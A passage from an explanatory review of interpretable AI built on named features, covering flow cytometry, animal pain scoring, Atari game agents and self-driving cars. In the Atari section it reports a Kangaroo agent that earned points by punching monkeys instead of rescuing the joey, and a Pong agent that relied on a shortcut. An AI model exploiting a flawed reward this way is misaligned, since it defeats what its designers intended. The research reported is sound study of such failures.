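A developer who uses such statistics somewhat limits what the model can learn from the scan, and still doesn't get a readable explanation. A saliency map of a learned network would at least show the doctor where to look. To make a statistic meaningful, the developer could test whether it matches something radiologists already name, such as a hazy patch in the lung. But radiologists would then have to label examples, as they would for a concept bottleneck.

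### Flow cytometry

In flow cytometry, laboratory staff choose what to measure before they run a sample. They mix the sample with antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and attach to particular proteins. The cells then pass through a laser beam one at a time, and the light from each cell shows how much of each protein is on its surface. *Flow cytometry datasets consisting of peripheral blood and bone marrow samples* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes samples with ten measurements for each of more than 100,000 cells.

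Each measurement has a name, but a million numbers are too many to read individually, so specialists plot the cells and draw boundaries around groups of them, which is called gating. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnostic Cytology and Genomic Testing for Hematologic Disorders* reports that a deep network reduced gating time from 15 minutes to 12 seconds per case in a search for leukaemia cells left after treatment.

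Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*, instead developed a system whose rules refer to the measured proteins. Their system, FlowXAI, helps diagnose a group of cancers that affect white blood cells. It works in three stages:

1. For every pair of measurements, it divides a plot of the cells into nine tiles and records the share of cells in each. Eleven measurements give 55 pairs and therefore 495 tiles. It flags samples whose shares are very unusual, so that developers can leave them out of training.
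2. It learns rules that pick out groups of cells by their protein levels. A rule might select cells with both CD19 and CD5, a combination typical of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Several sets of rules contribute to the diagnosis.
3. It rates the diagnosis as confident, probable or challenging, depending on how far the sets of rules agree.

In Thrun and colleagues' tests, FlowXAI distinguished types of lymphoma almost as well as a deep network. It scored 0.82 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and the network scored 0.83. Using named features therefore reduced performance only slightly. Thrun and colleagues also claim that FlowXAI performed comparably with about a hundredth of the training samples, but these scores came from training FlowXAI on 15,594 samples and the network on 18,274.

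A separate experiment trained FlowXAI on only 512 samples, about a 36th as many as the network.

| FlowXAI's rating of its diagnosis | Share of test samples | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 49% | 0.87 |
| Probable | 30% | 0.62 |
| Challenging | 21% | 0.23 |

FlowXAI beat the network's 0.83 only on the half of the samples it was confident about, whereas the network's score covered its whole test set. A network would probably also score higher if its hardest cases were excluded. The researchers also chose the 512 samples from those that the first stage had found typical in a much larger collection, which a hospital with only 512 samples could not have done.

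A test on 638 samples from a second centre is closer to that hospital's situation. Thrun and colleagues retrained FlowXAI on 200 of these samples because the centre used different antibodies. FlowXAI then separated healthy people from lymphoma patients with an accuracy of 99% in confident cases, 89% in probable ones and 69% in challenging ones. This is about 92% overall for typical samples, though the task is easier than distinguishing types of lymphoma.

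A doctor can use the ratings alone to see which cases need more attention. With the rules, she can also look at the group of cells behind a diagnosis on the kind of plot she already uses. Thrun and colleagues measured how accurate the diagnoses and ratings were, but they didn't measure whether doctors understood the rules or caught mistakes with them. Checking the rules carefully would also take up some of the time that automation saves.

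FlowXAI could not clearly separate some lymphomas, and its performance still differed between types when each had the same number of training samples. Thrun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the antibodies, which did not measure enough of what distinguishes those types. A laboratory could add another antibody, which would give every later sample a new named feature without anyone labelling cells.

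### Pain in animals

Animals cannot describe their pain, so vets have to judge it from faces, posture and behaviour. They can do this systematically by recording *facial action units*, which are movements of particular facial muscles. Researchers first defined them for people and later adapted them to other primates, horses, dogs and cats. A grimace scale is quicker to use because it covers only a few parts of the face that change with pain.

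Broomé, Feighelstein and colleagues (2022), in *Going Deeper than Tracking*, surveyed 20 projects on the automatic recognition of pain and emotion in mammals. They point out that people using the fuller coding systems, which record every movement, do not have to expect any particular result, whereas someone filling in a pain scale is always looking for pain. The fuller systems take more labour, since coders need long training and researchers have to check that different coders agree.

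Action units could serve as the concepts in a bottleneck model that scores pain, as facial signs did in the sheep model described earlier. This could make better use of small datasets. Coders can label narrowed eyes in a photograph even if nobody knows whether the animal was in pain, so the network that detects the signs could be trained on many more pictures than the network that computes the score. With eight signs, the scoring network could be a weighted sum with only eight weights to learn.

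The lack of reliable labels is harder to overcome. In eight of the 20 projects, people labelled the animals' states only from their behaviour. If experts score a sheep's pain from its ears and eyes, and a model predicts those scores from the same features, high accuracy shows that the model applies the scale as the experts do, but not that the scale measures pain.

Another eight projects based their labels only on what had happened to the animal, such as a veterinary procedure. This avoids the circularity, but two animals may react differently to the same procedure. Stress can also look like pain, as Broomé and colleagues note of horses kept in isolation. A network trained directly on such labels might learn to detect stress, and its pain score alone would not reveal the mistake.

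Named features make these problems easier to investigate. If a high score depends on narrowed eyes, a vet can consider whether the animal is frightened or belongs to a breed whose eyes always look narrow. This matters most when someone must defend a decision, such as whether a farm's way of castrating lambs causes unacceptable pain. The case for designed features is weaker for a camera that monitors stables overnight and alerts a vet to examine the horse, as it is for bedside warnings in a hospital.

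### Object-based agents in games

Games allow a clearer test because researchers can check what an agent relies on by changing the game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for nine Atari games that choose their actions through named objects and relations. The agents, called SCoBots, work as follows:

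1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as speed or the distance between two objects.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from the relations, and an algorithm then turns it into a decision tree, a series of simple questions about their values.

The finished agent acts by following the tree, so its path through the tree faithfully explains each action. In a skiing game, for example, one agent turned right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

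In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for this game revealed a less sensible strategy, in which the agent largely ignored the ball and chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with its opponent's. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights is above 0.99.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Both the object-based agent and ordinary agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the pixel agents had marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing sensibly. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they couldn't show that the agents were using it in place of the ball. Greydanus and colleagues had suspected a different *Pong* agent of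 exploiting predictable movements, but they could not confirm it from their saliency maps.

Named features did not prevent the shortcut, because the opponent's position was one of them, but they did make the shortcut easy to find and remove. When the researchers took the opponent off the list of objects, SCoBots learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible. The developer of a pixel agent could paint over the opponent's paddle, but would first have to discover that the agent was relying on it.

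Named features can also help developers specify what they want. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up to rescue her joey, but agents earned more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The fault was in the reward, so changing the agent's inputs would not have fixed it. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between the mother and the joey, and the agent completed the level.

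SCoBots scored at least as well as the pixel agents in all nine games and slightly better in five. But they had an advantage, because the researchers had removed concepts they considered unimportant and added rewards in some games. This help raised SCoBots' scores in the skiing game from below random play to human level.

They also read the objects from the game's memory instead of extracting them from the screen. To imitate a less reliable extractor, the researchers hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels. Versions that kept the network instead of the tree still learned well in every game except *Kangaroo*. A list of objects is not enough for every game. For example, the agent in *Ms. Pac-Man* has to find its way through a maze, but the list doesn't include the walls.

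Later research tested whether object-based agents cope better when a game changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified games, for example by stopping all the traffic on a road that a chicken has to cross. About 130 people practised an original game and then played a changed version. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores usually fell.

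SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected object-based agents, but most changes to how a game worked still affected them. IMPALA, an agent trained on pixels, lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games but still outscored expert humans on average across the altered games. Named features therefore made agents less fragile, but a developer who cared only about the final score might still have chosen IMPALA.

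*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains why an agent that knows the positions of the ball and the opponent still cannot tell from their correlation which one it needs to follow. The paper proposes extracting a causal model of the game, so that the agent can learn to respond to the ball even when the opponent behaves differently.

Other researchers have tried to keep some of the benefits of objects without defining so many features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) hides everything on the screen except the objects, then trains an ordinary network on the remaining pixels. *CDE* (2025) argues that SCoBots need a new list of concepts for each environment, and uses the outlines of objects instead. A vision-language model helps supply the outlines, which the agent treats as imperfect training examples rather than relying on them directly.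 Both methods need less design work, but neither makes the agent base its decisions on quantities such as distance or speed.

### Named objects in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars can divide the driving task among modules that pass named features to one another. Wörmann and colleagues describe three main modules. The perception module uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find pedestrians, vehicles and other objects. The interpretation module estimates what each object might do next, and the planning module chooses a path.

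In this arrangement, designed features connect the modules, while networks inside each module can learn their own representations. A perception network might learn its own way to recognise people, as long as it outputs "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Wörmann and colleagues cite a comparison in which a well-trained general object detector outperformed detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. Developers can therefore benefit from general learning methods and still require an output that people understand.

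The named features help engineers find faults. If a car fails to stop for a pedestrian, they can check whether the perception module failed to detect her, the interpretation module predicted that she would wait, or the planning module produced an unsafe path. They can also test each module separately. Wörmann and colleagues report that both developers and users want to understand a system's decisions, partly to find and remove its weaknesses.

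The drawback is that each module can lose information the next one needs. Suppose the perception module detects a shape with a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, but reports only objects with a chance above 50%, so the planner's input shows an empty road. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 0.01%. The developer can correct this by having the perception module pass on the probability as well as the object's label.

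Other omissions are harder to correct. A list of positions and speeds might not record that a pedestrian is looking at her phone, which makes her more likely to step into the road. The developer could add "looking at phone" as a feature, but would need labelled examples and a reliable way to detect it from a moving car.

An *end-to-end* system avoids these boundaries by using a single network trained to turn camera images into steering and braking. It can learn from recordings of human drivers, with their actions as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the pedestrians. It could learn to use the phone, or any other visible clue, even if no developer had thought of it.

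The network could also learn a shortcut like the one in *Pong*. Cars ahead usually brake at a red light, so the network might learn to stop for their brake lights instead of the light itself, and then drive through a red light on an empty road. An engineer who suspected this could test it by removing the car ahead in a simulator.

A hybrid system trains the network to produce both driving commands and a readable description of the scene. Engineers can check the description, and it may be accurate. But if the network computes the description and the commands separately, the description may not explain the commands, which is the same weakness as in the melanoma classifier with two outputs.

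The description explains the driving better if the planner has to use it. Engineers could test this in a simulator by deleting a pedestrian from the description but leaving the camera images unchanged. If the car still brakes, the planner may be getting information about the pedestrian from elsewhere in the network. This second source could make the car safer when the description is wrong, but the description would not fully explain why the car braked.
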